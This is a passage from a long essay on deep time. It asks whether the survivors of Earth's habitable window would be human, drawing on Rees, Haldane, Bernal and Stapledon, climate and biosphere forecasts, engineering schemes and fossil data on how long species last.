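# Would the civilisation that outlives a habitable Earth be human? Deep time, successors and the continuity of humanity

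## The question and the time involved

Earth's surface should stay fit for complex life for roughly another one to two billion years. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. For about a century, scientists, philosophers and novelists have asked who might still be alive when Earth stops being habitable, here or among the stars, and whether it would be right to call them human. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's former Astronomer Royal, wrote around 2016 in a chapter for BBVA OpenMind that whatever creatures watch the Sun die, some six billion years from now, will not be human, and will differ from us as much as we differ from "a bug".

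One of Rees's two reasons is the amount of time left. The Sun formed 4.5 billion years ago and has fuel for about six billion more, so evolution could have more time ahead than behind. In *Deep Time And The Far Future*, Rees objects to the common picture of humans as the culmination of evolution and thinks it just as plausible that we have not reached the halfway stage. The changes still to come could then be larger than those that turned single cells into people. Darwin inferred that no living species would pass on its likeness unaltered to the distant future, and Rees points out that this future is far longer than Darwin knew.

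The other reason is speed. Natural selection usually needs about a million years to change a species much, but engineers working on genomes, implants or machine minds need not wait that long. Rees thinks that natural selection has probably slowed in rich countries anyway and that "directed" evolution will replace it. The change would be fastest among people who leave Earth, because they would have to adapt their bodies to other atmospheres and gravities. Cautious forecasters, including Rees, allow centuries for machines to overtake human abilities. A short version of the same argument, published by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), puts such timescales at less than a millionth of the time ahead. A millionth of six billion years is 6,000 years, so the point would hold even if the cautious forecasts were ten times too short.

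The comparison with a bug is roughly right. The human and insect lines split nearly 600 million years ago and both have kept changing since, so well over a billion years of evolution separate a person from a beetle. A similar span would separate us from a descendant living one to two billion years from now. But a long time doesn't guarantee great change, and some lineages change much less than others. Rees's argument from speed also assumes that people, or enough of them, would want to change, though anyone who could rewrite a genome quickly could use the same tools to keep it as it was. Not everyone would have to make the same choice. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Rees said an early catastrophe was less plausible than a future in which humans carry on as humans on Earth, with some setbacks and some evolution, while the life that spreads into space redesigns itself.

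Rees's date also lies far beyond the end of a habitable Earth. Wild (2026), in *Study suggests life on Earth has around 1.8 billion years left*, reports an estimate that would end life on the planet some four billion years before the Sun dies. Anyone who sees the Sun die will therefore have left Earth, or rebuilt it, long before. Life on Earth is already about four billion years old, so if it has 1.8 billion left, more than two thirds of its run is over, and the remark about the halfway stage holds only if life gets off the planet.

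### The durations side by side

Suppose that the next billion years, the low end of the range for how long complex life can last on Earth, took one calendar year. The table shows how long some familiar periods of the past would last on that scale (Myr stands for a million years, Gyr for a billion).

| Span | Actual length | Length on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | about 5,000 years | under 3 minutes |
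| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years | a little over 2½ hours |
| Since the human and chimpanzee lines split | 6 to 7 Myr | 2 to 2½ days |
| Mammals | about 225 Myr | nearly 12 weeks |
| Animals | 600 Myr or more | 7 months or more |
| Remaining window for complex life | 1 to 2 Gyr | 1 to 2 years |
| Remaining life of the Sun, on Rees's figure | 6 Gyr | 6 years |

To survive through that year, *Homo sapiens* would have to last more than three thousand times as long as it has so far. Mammals have existed for less than a quarter of that total. Earth will probably become uninhabitable for mammals well before it does for the last plants, and microbes will survive longest.

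### What exactly is in dispute

Arguments about the far future often confuse three questions. The first is whether the survivors will be *Homo sapiens*. This is a matter of forecasting, as in Rees's claim, and the evidence comes from extinction rates, the pace of evolution and the prospects of engineering. The second is whether the survivors would have to be *Homo sapiens*. That depends on what is possible, for instance whether a mind with no human body could run a civilisation at all, or whether a species that wanted to stay the same could do so for a billion years. The third is whether non-human survivors would continue humanity, and whether it would matter if they did not. Astronomy and biology can describe such beings, but whether they continue us is a philosophical question.

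Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Someone could agree with Rees that the survivors will be unrecognisable and still regard them as a mature form of humanity, or believe that an unchanged human species might last to the end without seeing any special reason to want that. Much depends on what "humanity" means. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, among others, use the word broadly enough to include successors very unlike us.

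There are six serious candidates for the survivor. Unchanged humans would be people whom a biologist today would still class as *Homo sapiens*. Evolved or engineered descendants would come from us by ordinary parentage, but natural selection or deliberate genetic change would have made them something else. An upload is a mind that has moved from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processing. A machine successor is an artificial intelligence that takes over from humans and is not a copy of any particular human mind. Uplifted animals are non-human animals, perhaps chimpanzees or parrots, deliberately raised to human-like intelligence. The last candidate is a species that evolves after us from another branch of life and becomes intelligent without our help.

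A "successor" is anything that takes humanity's place, while a "posthuman" successor is one that descends from us, by evolution or technology, and is no longer human. Martin Rees thinks machines are the most likely successors, because a brain made of cells has chemical and metabolic limits that electronic computers do not. Visitors from another star could in principle take our place as well. Fox (2026) reports in *Martin Rees* that Rees thinks evidence of simple alien life could emerge within ten to twenty years but is less hopeful about finding intelligent civilisations.

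### Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon

H. G. Wells split humanity into two species in *The Time Machine* (1895). Between 1927 and 1930, three British writers worked out most of the possibilities that people still argue about.

The geneticist and biochemist J. B. S. Haldane included a story called "The Last Judgment" in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927). It is told as a broadcast to infants on Venus some forty million years from now. The people of Earth have drawn power from the tides for so long that they have slowed the planet's spin and disturbed the Moon's orbit, and eventually the Moon comes close enough to break up and destroy them. Most of them see it coming and do little. A few hundred thousand decide that "though men died, man should live for ever", and set out to breed a race that can stand the heat and thin oxygen of Venus. After ten thousand years of selection, their descendants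 can live on a tenth of the oxygen. They send 1,734 large projectiles to Venus, and eleven land safely.

Haldane does not make the result attractive. The colonists have new senses, one of which keeps the voice of the community in every head, awake or asleep, and they have got rid of pity as a superfluous emotion. They change so fast that the crew of the last projectile from Earth cannot have children with them, so they use the newcomers for experiments. By the usual test of interbreeding, the rescuers of "man" are a new species. In an epilogue Haldane calls their society a "monstrous ant-heap" and places his own ideal somewhere between it and the pleasure-seekers who died on Earth. Forty million years ago our ancestors were mammals, probably recognisable as monkeys, and Haldane stopped his story at forty million years because he could imagine a future change of that size. He could not imagine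 one as large as the change since four hundred million years ago, when our ancestors were primitive fish. The habitability window is at least twice as long as those four hundred million years.

In a short book published in 1929, the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed remaking humans by surgery, because he thought breeding was too slow and could never overcome the limits of flesh and blood. After sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life, a person would give up the body. The brain would live on in a cylinder, with an artificial blood supply and whatever sense organs and limbs its owner chose to attach. Brains could then join together, and the compound mind would outlive its members because each would pass on its memories before it died. Synthetic parts would gradually replace the cells, resulting in a new life that keeps "none of the substance and all the spirit of the old".

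Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance, and expected it to produce "virtually a new species", or several. The people who changed, perhaps a tenth of the population and mostly scientists, would live in space, and the rest would keep the Earth, possibly as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants never notice the keepers. Bernal saw two ways to describe this outcome. Either the scientists have become a new species and left humanity behind, or humanity, "the humanity that counts", has moved on and left behind those who would not change. The facts are the same in both descriptions, which differ only in who is called humanity, and the second plainly suits the people in the cylinders.

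Bernal argued before Rees that space favours machines over bodies, but the two differ on interstellar travel. Rees reserves it for posthumans, since with any known technology the journey outlasts a human life. Bernal had described how people as they are could make the journey, using hollow globes about ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand, from which "colonies of ancestors" could set out so that remote descendants might arrive. He admitted that this would take more self-sacrifice than anyone could ask for at present. Still, if this is feasible at all, a long journey does not by itself require a new kind of traveller.

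Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) takes these ideas to the largest scale. It tells the story of eighteen successive human species over two billion years, on Earth, then Venus, then Neptune, and is narrated by a member of the last species. We are the First Men, and our whole history is too short to show on the later time charts. Some of the species arise by natural selection and others are made by their predecessors. The Fourteenth Men survive for three hundred million years with only minor biological change, repeatedly building and wrecking civilisations, while the Seventeenth last a few hundred thousand years before they design their own replacements. Stapledon's preface calls the book an essay in myth and disclaims prophecy, so it is not evidence of what will happen, but it supplies cases in more detail than most philosophers have. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* notes that Stapledon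 acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to a later novel, *Star Maker* (1937).

Human nature is one candidate for what carries on from one of these species to the next. Heller (2022), in *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, lists "Human Nature" as a principal character, and Stapledon writes in *Last Men in London*, a companion novel, that the book has "no hero but Man". But Stapledon's narrator calls human nature fluid and mocks writers who imagine it as fixed. The Eighth Men, who must abandon Venus and cannot live on Neptune themselves, devote their last centuries to making a creature that can carry "the torch of mentality" to the new planet. They want minds to survive, and they accept that those minds will have bodies unlike their own.

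The Ninth Men are too frail for Neptune, and their descendants evolve into grazers, carnivores, seals and small flying mammals. For about three hundred million years no creature on the planet has a human mind. Then a rabbit-like animal takes to digging and climbing, grows new fingers out of its knuckles and a new brain over the remains of the old one, and evolves into the Tenth Men. They inherit no memory, language or custom from the Ninth Men, but they crave food, love, glory and companionship as the Ninth did. The narrator counts them as human, and counts the beasts in between as part of man's career.

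At the end of the book the Last Men face the destruction of the Sun and scatter artificial spores among the stars, designed with a bias towards intelligence. The narrator calls them the seeds of "a new humanity", yet also says that with the death of the Last Men "the actual theme of mankind now ceases for ever". This is odd if mentality is the standard, since the spores are more likely to produce minds than the grazers of Neptune were. But the spores, unlike the grazers, have no parents. The unbroken line of births that runs from the First Men through the rabbit to the Eighteenth ends with their manufacture. On this reading, descent holds Stapledon's "man" together more than mind or memory does, whatever the Eighth Men believed they were saving.

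## How long Earth stays habitable, and for whom

Earth will stop being habitable because the Sun brightens as it ages. Fusion makes its core denser, and a denser core burns faster. The Sun is already about 30% brighter than when it began steadily burning hydrogen (Goldblatt and Watson 2012, *The Runaway Greenhouse*). The formula used in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf 2026) makes it 9% brighter than today in one billion years and 20% brighter in two.

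The effect of the extra light on Earth's surface depends largely on the weathering of rock. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, some of which dissolves in rain. The rain reacts with silicate rocks and washes calcium and bicarbonate into the sea, where shell-building animals turn them into calcium carbonate. The moving sea floor carries the carbonate down into the mantle, where heat turns it back into silicate and frees the carbon dioxide, which volcanoes release again. Rain dissolves rock faster in a warm climate, so warming draws carbon dioxide out of the air and weakens the greenhouse effect. This feedback takes about half a million years to respond.

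As the Sun brightens, the thermostat lowers the level of carbon dioxide, which plants need. Most plants, including most trees, use a form of photosynthesis called C3, which in the usual models stops at about 150 parts per million (ppm), compared with more than 400 ppm in today's air. Maize, sugar cane and many grasses use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates the gas inside the leaf and works at 10 ppm or less. A strong thermostat would therefore keep Earth cool but leave plants without enough carbon dioxide, while under a weak one they would eventually die of heat. Land animals depend on plants, so they would die out in either case.

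### Why the forecasts grew longer

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that the photosynthetic biosphere would last another 100 million years. They expected carbon dioxide to fall to 150 ppm by then, and assumed that the biosphere would end when C3 plants did. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting argued that C4 plants could survive down to 10 ppm, a level they expected in 900 million years. They calculated that Earth's average temperature would pass 50 °C, their limit for plants, in 1.5 billion years. Ten later estimates all fell between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. Haqq-Misra and Wolf point out that most of these studies borrowed their climate calculations from Caldeira and Kasting or from closely related models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

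Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, replaced two of the inherited assumptions: how strongly weathering responds to warmth, and what plants can endure. They kept the standard weathering equation:

W / W₀ = e^((T − T₀) / Tₑ) × (p / p₀)^β

W is the global rate of weathering, T the average surface temperature and p the carbon dioxide in the soil, and a zero marks the pre-industrial value. Tₑ is the warming that multiplies weathering by about 2.7, and β sets how strongly weathering responds to carbon dioxide. Over long periods, weathering removes carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supply it. If volcanoes keep supplying it at today's rate, the left side stays at 1, so p must fall as T rises, and the product of Tₑ and β determines how far. With Caldeira and Kasting's values (13.7 degrees and 0.25), ten degrees of warming requires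 an eighteenfold fall in soil carbon dioxide. With values fitted to the record of past climates (31 degrees and 0.41), the fall is only about twofold.

The loss of plants also slows the decline in atmospheric carbon dioxide. Plant roots keep carbon dioxide in soil at roughly ten times its level in the air, so when plants dwindle, rock dissolves more slowly and removes less of the gas from the air. In a typical model run by Graham and colleagues, C3 plants disappear after 0.8 billion years, and atmospheric carbon dioxide stops falling and begins to rise around 1.1 billion years from now. Heat, rather than a lack of carbon dioxide, kills the C4 plants after about 1.8 billion years.

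That date depends on how much heat and how little carbon dioxide plants can survive. Graham and colleagues raised the temperature limit from 50 °C to 65 °C because of a grass, *Dichanthelium lanuginosum*, that stays healthy for weeks with its roots at 65 °C for ten hours a day. It does so only when colonised by a particular fungus that is itself infected with a particular virus, and it is unclear whether whole ecosystems could live this way. The team also lowered the minimum carbon dioxide level for C4 plants from 10 ppm to 2.9 ppm. Restoring either old limit would shorten the forecast by a few hundred million years. Their main forecast of 1.6 to 1.86 billion years applies if weathering responds weakly to heat or strongly to carbon dioxide. If it instead responds strongly to heat and weakly to carbon dioxide, plants in the same model starve after 0.55 billion years.

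Rock also weathers on the sea floor, which Graham's model had left out. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, found that a strong sea-floor response shortens the forecast by about 300 million years and makes starvation the cause of death again. They then let volcanic output vary at random, running 10,000 simulations for each of six patterns of variation. Under 1% of the simulated biospheres died within 800 million years when the swings were modest, but 84% did when they were largest. Intermediate swings best matched reconstructions of the past billion years, and they also killed a sizeable share early, which is hard to square with the paper's title. Part of this may be an artefact, since large swings often took the simulated volcanoes close to zero output. Zhu and colleagues still think that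 the biosphere is likely to last more than a billion years.

### Twenty-nine simulations

Haqq-Misra, of the research institute Blue Marble Space, and Wolf simulated the climates that would result from the two extremes weathering could produce, without modelling weathering itself. The simulations were in three dimensions, with winds, clouds and ice. They ran 29, each with a different combination of sunlight and carbon dioxide, for the present and for five dates up to two billion years ahead.

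In the weak-weathering extreme, carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm and the average temperature rises from today's 15 °C to 28 °C in one billion years, 36 °C in 1.5 billion and 75 °C in two billion. In the strong-weathering extreme, the temperature stays at 15 °C while carbon dioxide falls to 34 ppm, 6 ppm and 0.45 ppm at the same three dates. Applying the limits of what plants can survive gives five possible ends to plant life.

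| Time from now | Extreme | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 Gyr | Strong weathering | Carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm, the traditional limit for C4 plants |
| 1.64 Gyr | Strong weathering | It falls to 2.9 ppm, the C4 limit of Graham and colleagues |
| 1.68 Gyr | Weak weathering | The average temperature passes 50 °C, too hot for most land plants |
| 1.84 Gyr | Strong weathering | Carbon dioxide falls to 1 ppm, a tentative limit for cacti and some water plants |
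| 1.87 Gyr | Weak weathering | The average temperature passes 65 °C, too hot for all land plants |

Cacti and agaves are in the table because some CAM plants, the group they belong to, recycle the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Many water plants can use bicarbonate dissolved in the water, and faster weathering would make bicarbonate more plentiful. Haqq-Misra and Wolf acknowledge that they chose the 1 ppm limit without laboratory data.

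The dates are late partly because the three-dimensional model warms less under a brighter Sun than the simpler models did. The two overheating dates are also less exact than they look, because they come from drawing a straight line between the last two sets of simulations, which are half a billion years apart. Real warming may not be linear. An earlier version of the same model jumped abruptly to a much hotter state when sunlight had risen by 12.5%, an increase the Sun will reach in about 1.3 billion years. The dates are also not wholly independent of Graham's, since they use the same limits of 2.9 ppm and 65 °C.

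### When the oceans go

Plants will have this long only if the oceans last. Earth can lose them in two ways. At present, a cold layer high in the atmosphere freezes out most water vapour before it can rise further. In the first way, a "moist greenhouse", this layer moves up into thinner air and lets more vapour through. Sunlight then splits the water molecules, and the hydrogen escapes to space.

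A "runaway greenhouse" is more severe. Goldblatt and Watson explain that a thick, steamy atmosphere can send only about 300 watts per square metre of heat to space, even as the ground beneath it gets hotter. Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. If that exceeds the limit, the oceans evaporate and the ground keeps heating until it reaches about 1,100 °C, hot enough to shed heat at wavelengths that water vapour does not block.

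Climate models disagree by about a billion years on when a runaway greenhouse will begin. Leconte and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, used a three-dimensional model and put the threshold at 375 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight, averaged over the globe. Earth now receives about 340, and the brightening Sun will raise that to 375 in roughly 1.1 billion years. In 2015 Eric Wolf and Brian Toon used another three-dimensional model and calculated that serious water loss would begin after about 2.1 billion years and a runaway at 2.19 billion. If the earlier date is right, Earth would be losing its oceans before any of the five ends in the table. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a descendant of the model that gives the later date, so their results can't show which date is right.

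Water loss might also slow once plants have died out. *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) points out that less oxygen means less ozone, which would make the air below the stratosphere colder and let less water vapour rise through it. Some microbes might survive near the poles and at high altitudes until about 2.8 billion years from now.

### An earlier end for animals

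Animals need oxygen as well as food. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimated that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years. They expect it to drop sharply, before the planet loses much of its water. A person would suffocate well before oxygen fell to that level. Ozaki and Reinhard used the older, stronger estimate of weathering, so if plants survive longer than that estimate implies, the drop would presumably come later. Graham and colleagues held oxygen at today's level, and the two results have not yet been combined.

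*Future diversity and lifespan of metazoans under global warming and oxygen depletion* (Kaiho, 2026) forecasts the future of animal life from the fossil record of past mass extinctions. Diversity would start to decline in about half a billion years. Land animals would disappear after about 0.9 billion years and marine animals after about 1.0 billion. The slow loss of oxygen and carbon dioxide would gradually reduce animal life, and bursts of volcanic warming would kill the remaining animals once the climate was already near their limit of about 46 °C. When Kaiho removed these bursts from the model, land animals lasted only about 100 million years longer. The forecast relies on the older projections of carbon dioxide and oxygen, so it may be too early for the same reasons.

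Mammals could die out much sooner, in about 250 million years, when the continents should merge again. Alexander Farnsworth, a climate scientist at Bristol, and his colleagues simulated temperature, wind, rain and humidity on one version of the new supercontinent, Pangea Ultima, which would sit across the equator. They estimated future carbon dioxide from models of plate movement, ocean chemistry and biology (University of Bristol, *New research reveals extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals*, 2023). Then they calculated how much land would be cool enough for mammals to survive.

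Mammals can live on about two-thirds of the land today. *How the age of mammals could end* (Farnsworth, 2023) estimates that rearranging the continents alone would cut the share to 54%, and that a Sun 2.5% brighter would cut it further, to about a quarter. Extra volcanic carbon dioxide, for which the central estimate is 613 ppm, would leave 8 to 16%. The widely repeated figure of up to 92% uninhabitable is for a worst case of 1,120 ppm, according to Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction*. Humans, like other mammals, lose heat by evaporation, which fails in hot, humid air. Six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) can kill, and the limit may be as low as 31.5 °C.

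The Sun is almost certain to be brighter by then, but other scientists doubt the forecast, partly because the position of the land is uncertain. Scientific American's *Will the Next Supercontinent Really Drive Mammals to Extinction?* quotes the geologist Robert Stern, who calls the forecast "completely unfalsifiable". The geophysicist Dietmar Müller says it is unclear how long the next supercontinent will take to form. A rival reconstruction, Amasia, gathers the continents around the North Pole, where mammals would probably do well. In Kaiho's model, Amasia forms as a cold period begins, at the same date for which Farnsworth forecasts lethal heat. Mammals could also burrow or become nocturnal, and the change would be slow enough to allow some adaptation, although the evidence so far suggests that mammals evolve higher heat limits very slowly if at all.

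If Farnsworth is right, mammals would be left with about 12 million square kilometres of habitable land, which is 8 per cent of today's land and more than the area of Canada. That would be a catastrophe for wild mammals, but the land might hold a large human population, especially one with air conditioning. Farnsworth speculates that people might live in caves or come out at night, though he thinks leaving the planet would be preferable.

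### Whether survivors would have to leave

The most familiar tool is carbon dioxide. In the simulations by Haqq-Misra and Wolf, an Earth with about 11 ppm in its air two billion years from now has an average temperature of 27 °C. That temperature is cool enough for people, and 11 ppm is just enough for maize, even on the traditional limit. A civilisation that held the gas at that level would avoid both the starvation and the overheating in the table. The quantities are plausible. Graham and colleagues put the world's volcanic output at 7.5 trillion moles a year, or about a third of a billion tonnes, and people already emit roughly a hundred times that from fossil fuels. But this would add a few hundred million years at most, because it would not reduce the sunlight and Earth would still lose its oceans.

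Goldblatt and Watson describe a proposal to reduce sunlight with millions of small reflectors near the point between Earth and the Sun where the two bodies' gravitational pulls balance. The reflectors would block 1.8% of sunlight, enough to offset only about 200 million years of the Sun's brightening. Keeping sunlight at today's level for two billion years would mean blocking a sixth of it by the end. Each reflector would last perhaps a few decades, so someone would have to replace the whole fleet tens of millions of times.

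Goldblatt and Watson therefore prefer moving the Earth. Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001) worked out a method in *Astronomical engineering*. Engineers would nudge an icy body more than 100 kilometres across so that it swings just in front of Earth. The body's gravity would pull Earth forward a little and widen Earth's orbit, and the body would lose energy. It would then fly past Jupiter, regain that energy from the planet, and return for another pass. About a million passes, one roughly every 6,000 years, would carry Earth to 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun, where a year would last about 22 months. In 6.3 billion years, when the Sun will be 2.2 times as bright as now, Earth would receive as much sunlight there as it does today. The move could extend the life of the surface biosphere by up to five billion years.

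Goldblatt and Watson like the flyby method because it needs no constant upkeep, but that is true only compared with replacing reflectors every few decades. The time between passes would be longer than the whole history of writing, and the builders would have to aim correctly every time. In the example Korycansky and colleagues work through, the body comes within about 3,600 kilometres of the ground, and the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was only about 10 kilometres wide. *The 'Earth Rocket'* (2017) avoids flybys by throwing pieces of Earth into space as exhaust, and the planet has enough mass to continue this for several billion years.

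The most ambitious proposals alter the Sun. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention "star lifting", or removing gas from the Sun so that it burns more slowly. Harry (2026) simulated this in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*. A fleet of mirrors would use about 1% of the Sun's output to heat patches of its surface until material escaped. Removing 13% of the Sun's mass over some five billion years would keep Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. Harry also describes a shade that blocks the Sun completely and a replacement light powered by fusion in the giant planets, with fuel for 9.1 quadrillion years. If the shade failed, the biosphere would die within hours. By these figures, the energy and material exist, but it is uncertain whether anyone could build such things, since some of the materials have never been made in bulk.

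The Sun's aging will eventually affect anyone who stays in the inner solar system. In Harry's simulation of a Sun that nobody has altered, steady hydrogen burning ends about 4.7 billion years from now. Some three billion years later, the Sun is a red giant almost 200 times as wide as today and nearly 2,800 times as bright. Within about another hundred million years, it has shrunk to a white dwarf a tenth as bright as today's Sun, and it keeps fading. Haqq-Misra and Wolf think the red giant will most likely swallow Earth. *The search for a strategy for mankind to survive the solar Red Giant catastrophe* (2008) calculates that Earth's orbit would have to be 52 times as wide, well beyond Pluto, for the planet to receive today's amount of sunlight when the Sun is brightest. It proposes moving Earth there and building an artificial sun.

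Closed habitats need much less engineering, and a civilisation could build them on Earth or away from it. Crops under glass would not depend on the carbon dioxide in the outside air, and sealed rooms can have their own oxygen supply. A sealed habitat on the surface would work until a runaway greenhouse made the ground too hot for the habitat's cooling system. A habitat in space would be limited by its supply of energy and materials. Haqq-Misra and Wolf report that Robin Wordsworth and colleagues have grown green algae under Mars-like air using common biological materials. Bernal's hollow globes could house unmodified people for as long as someone maintained the globes.

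### What the window demands

Without technology, land mammals have roughly 250 million to a billion years left, depending on how the continents move and how long the oxygen lasts. After that, any survivors that still breathe air and eat plants will need to control their surroundings, on Earth or elsewhere. The astronomy doesn't determine what kind of beings they would be. People with bodies like ours could live in sealed habitats, regulate carbon dioxide levels or live on an Earth moved to a wider orbit. So could their altered descendants or another intelligent species, which would have more time to evolve if Earth stays habitable longer. Machines that need neither air nor crops would survive more easily.

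Maintaining these systems is harder than starting them. Sunshades need replacing every few decades, and the asteroid needs steering every few thousand years, for as long as the Sun keeps brightening. If the builders forget how the system works or lose interest for long enough, the climate they were holding off arrives much faster than it would have naturally. A species can survive slow change by evolving, but it has little chance to do so if a sunshade fails suddenly. This engineering would let humans stay as they are, but it would also commit them to continuous upkeep, and no human institution has yet kept up such a task for even the few thousand years between asteroid passes.

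## How long one species lasts, on Earth and in space

Sealed habitats, managed carbon dioxide or a wider orbit could keep somewhere habitable for people like us, but only if *Homo sapiens* still exists to use it, and there is a short argument that it won't. Mammal species last a few million years at most. Earth might become uninhabitable for mammals in about 250 million years at the earliest, which is roughly a hundred times as long, and the window for land plants may be five to seven times longer again.

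The arithmetic is sound, but there are doubts about what palaeontologists mean when they say a species has ended, and about whether an average taken from fossil camels and sabre-toothed cats applies to humans, who can grow food in greenhouses.

### Fossil lifetimes

*Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* draws on more than 3,000 fossil species and finds that North American mammal species of the last 66 million years lasted about 2.3 million years on average. *Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) uses a range of 1.6 to 2.3 million years for mammals, and *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* gives 1 to 2 million. Another count, limited to larger North American mammals, gives an average of 3.2 million years, with deer, camels and their relatives lasting over 4 million. Some other groups last longer, though still far less than 250 million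 years. Conifer species average about 5 million years, invertebrates 11 million and cycads, which look like squat palms, about 15 million.

Our closest relatives lasted no longer than other mammal species. van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, collected dates for 17 hominins, the group that contains humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. A species almost certainly lived before its oldest known fossil and after its youngest, so they also estimated the true dates with a statistical model of how often fossils survive. The table shows the durations based on both sets of dates.

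| Species | From known fossils | Corrected for missing fossils |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* ("Lucy") | 0.70 Myr | 1.50 Myr |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 1.00 Myr | 1.83 Myr |
| *Homo habilis* | 0.70 Myr | 1.31 Myr |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.78 Myr | 2.11 Myr |
| Neanderthals | 0.09 Myr | 0.83 Myr |
| *Homo sapiens*, so far | 0.20 Myr | 0.33 Myr |

The correction can be large and uncertain. For example, the model puts the origin of Neanderthals between about 0.4 and 1.3 million years ago. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite a median duration of 620,000 years for hominin species, or 970,000 after a similar correction. By any of these figures, two million years is unusually long for a hominin species to last.

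### What palaeontologists count as an ending

Most of these numbers mix two different events. A species can die out, leaving nothing behind, or it can change until a palaeontologist gives the later fossils a new name. Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, separated the two. They were trying to explain why fossils imply much higher extinction rates than family trees built from the DNA of living species. Their equation for the rate at which species disappear from the fossil record is:

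μ* = μ + λₐ + λβ

Here μ is the rate at which species die out with no descendants, and λₐ is the rate at which one species turns into another without branching (anagenesis, which results in phyletic extinction). The last term, λβ, is the rate at which a species splits into two daughters that both get new names, so the parent "ends" although its descendants are alive. The parent does not end if a new species buds off and leaves it unchanged.

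One of their simulations used rates of 0.16 for dying out, 0.16 for gradual change and 0.14 for splitting, a total of 0.46. If the unit of time is a million years, an observer with a perfect set of fossils would report an average species lifetime of about 2.2 million years, close to the real figure for mammals. A line of descent would last over 6 million years before dying out.

Real animal groups differ in how much this matters. For cats, hyenas and their relatives, fossils gave rates 3 to 18 times as high as DNA did, and Silvestro and colleagues could explain the gap by gradual change and splitting. Among whales and the cattle family, gradual change probably produced more new species than budding did. For bears, dogs and penguins, the fossil and DNA rates agreed, which suggests that most of their species ended by dying out.

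Whether the survivors will be *Homo sapiens* depends on both the risk of dying out and the chance of gradually changing into another species. Only dying out would leave us without descendants, so the outlook for having them is better. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a DNA-based estimate for mammals of 0.023 extinctions per species per million years, or an average lifetime of 43 million years, though critics dispute the method. Where to draw the line between species in a gradual series is partly a choice, and depends on what makes a species the same over time.

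### The odds over 250 million years

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the risk of extinction as constant. With a constant risk and an average duration L, the chance that a species lasts for a time t is:

P = e^(−t/L)

The assumption goes back to Leigh Van Valen, an American evolutionary biologist. In 1973 he plotted how many members of various fossil groups survived to each age, and found that the risk of extinction did not depend on how old a group was. If that is right, being a young species does not make *Homo sapiens* less likely to go extinct. The table applies the formula to several values of L.

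| Average duration L | Where the value comes from | Chance of lasting 250 Myr | Chance of lasting 1 Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Myr | Hominins, corrected | 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 2.3 Myr | North American mammals | 10⁻⁴⁷ | 10⁻¹⁸⁹ |
| 10 Myr | Invertebrates, roughly | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁴³ |
| 43 Myr | Mammal lineages, from DNA | 0.3% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 360 Myr | Whatever gives an even chance over 250 Myr | 50% | 6% |

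A probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ is right only for someone certain that L is one million years, and nobody should be that certain about something so poorly understood. Someone who is 99% sure of that value but allows a 1% chance that technology raises L to a billion years should put the chance that the species lasts 250 million years at about 0.8%, nearly all of it from the 1% case. The fossil averages are therefore strong evidence about a species that lives as other mammals do, but much weaker evidence about one that doesn't. The main dispute is over whether anything could raise L a hundredfold or more.

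At the frequencies Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list, a species that lasted 250 million years would face about forty impacts by asteroids more than 5 kilometres wide. It would also face around ten flood basalts, the vast lava eruptions that geologists link to mass extinctions. From the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, the same team infers that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. The true risk could be far lower than this upper bound, but it would have to average 1 in 360 million a year to give a species an even chance of lasting 250 million years.

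Risks of our own making are harder to estimate and probably larger. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in human extinction. On that assumption, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, as much as in 120,000 years at the average rate needed to last the window. The risk need not be constant, however. A species could get through a few dangerous centuries and then become very safe, so its survival depends on the total risk over time.

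### How far the genome would drift

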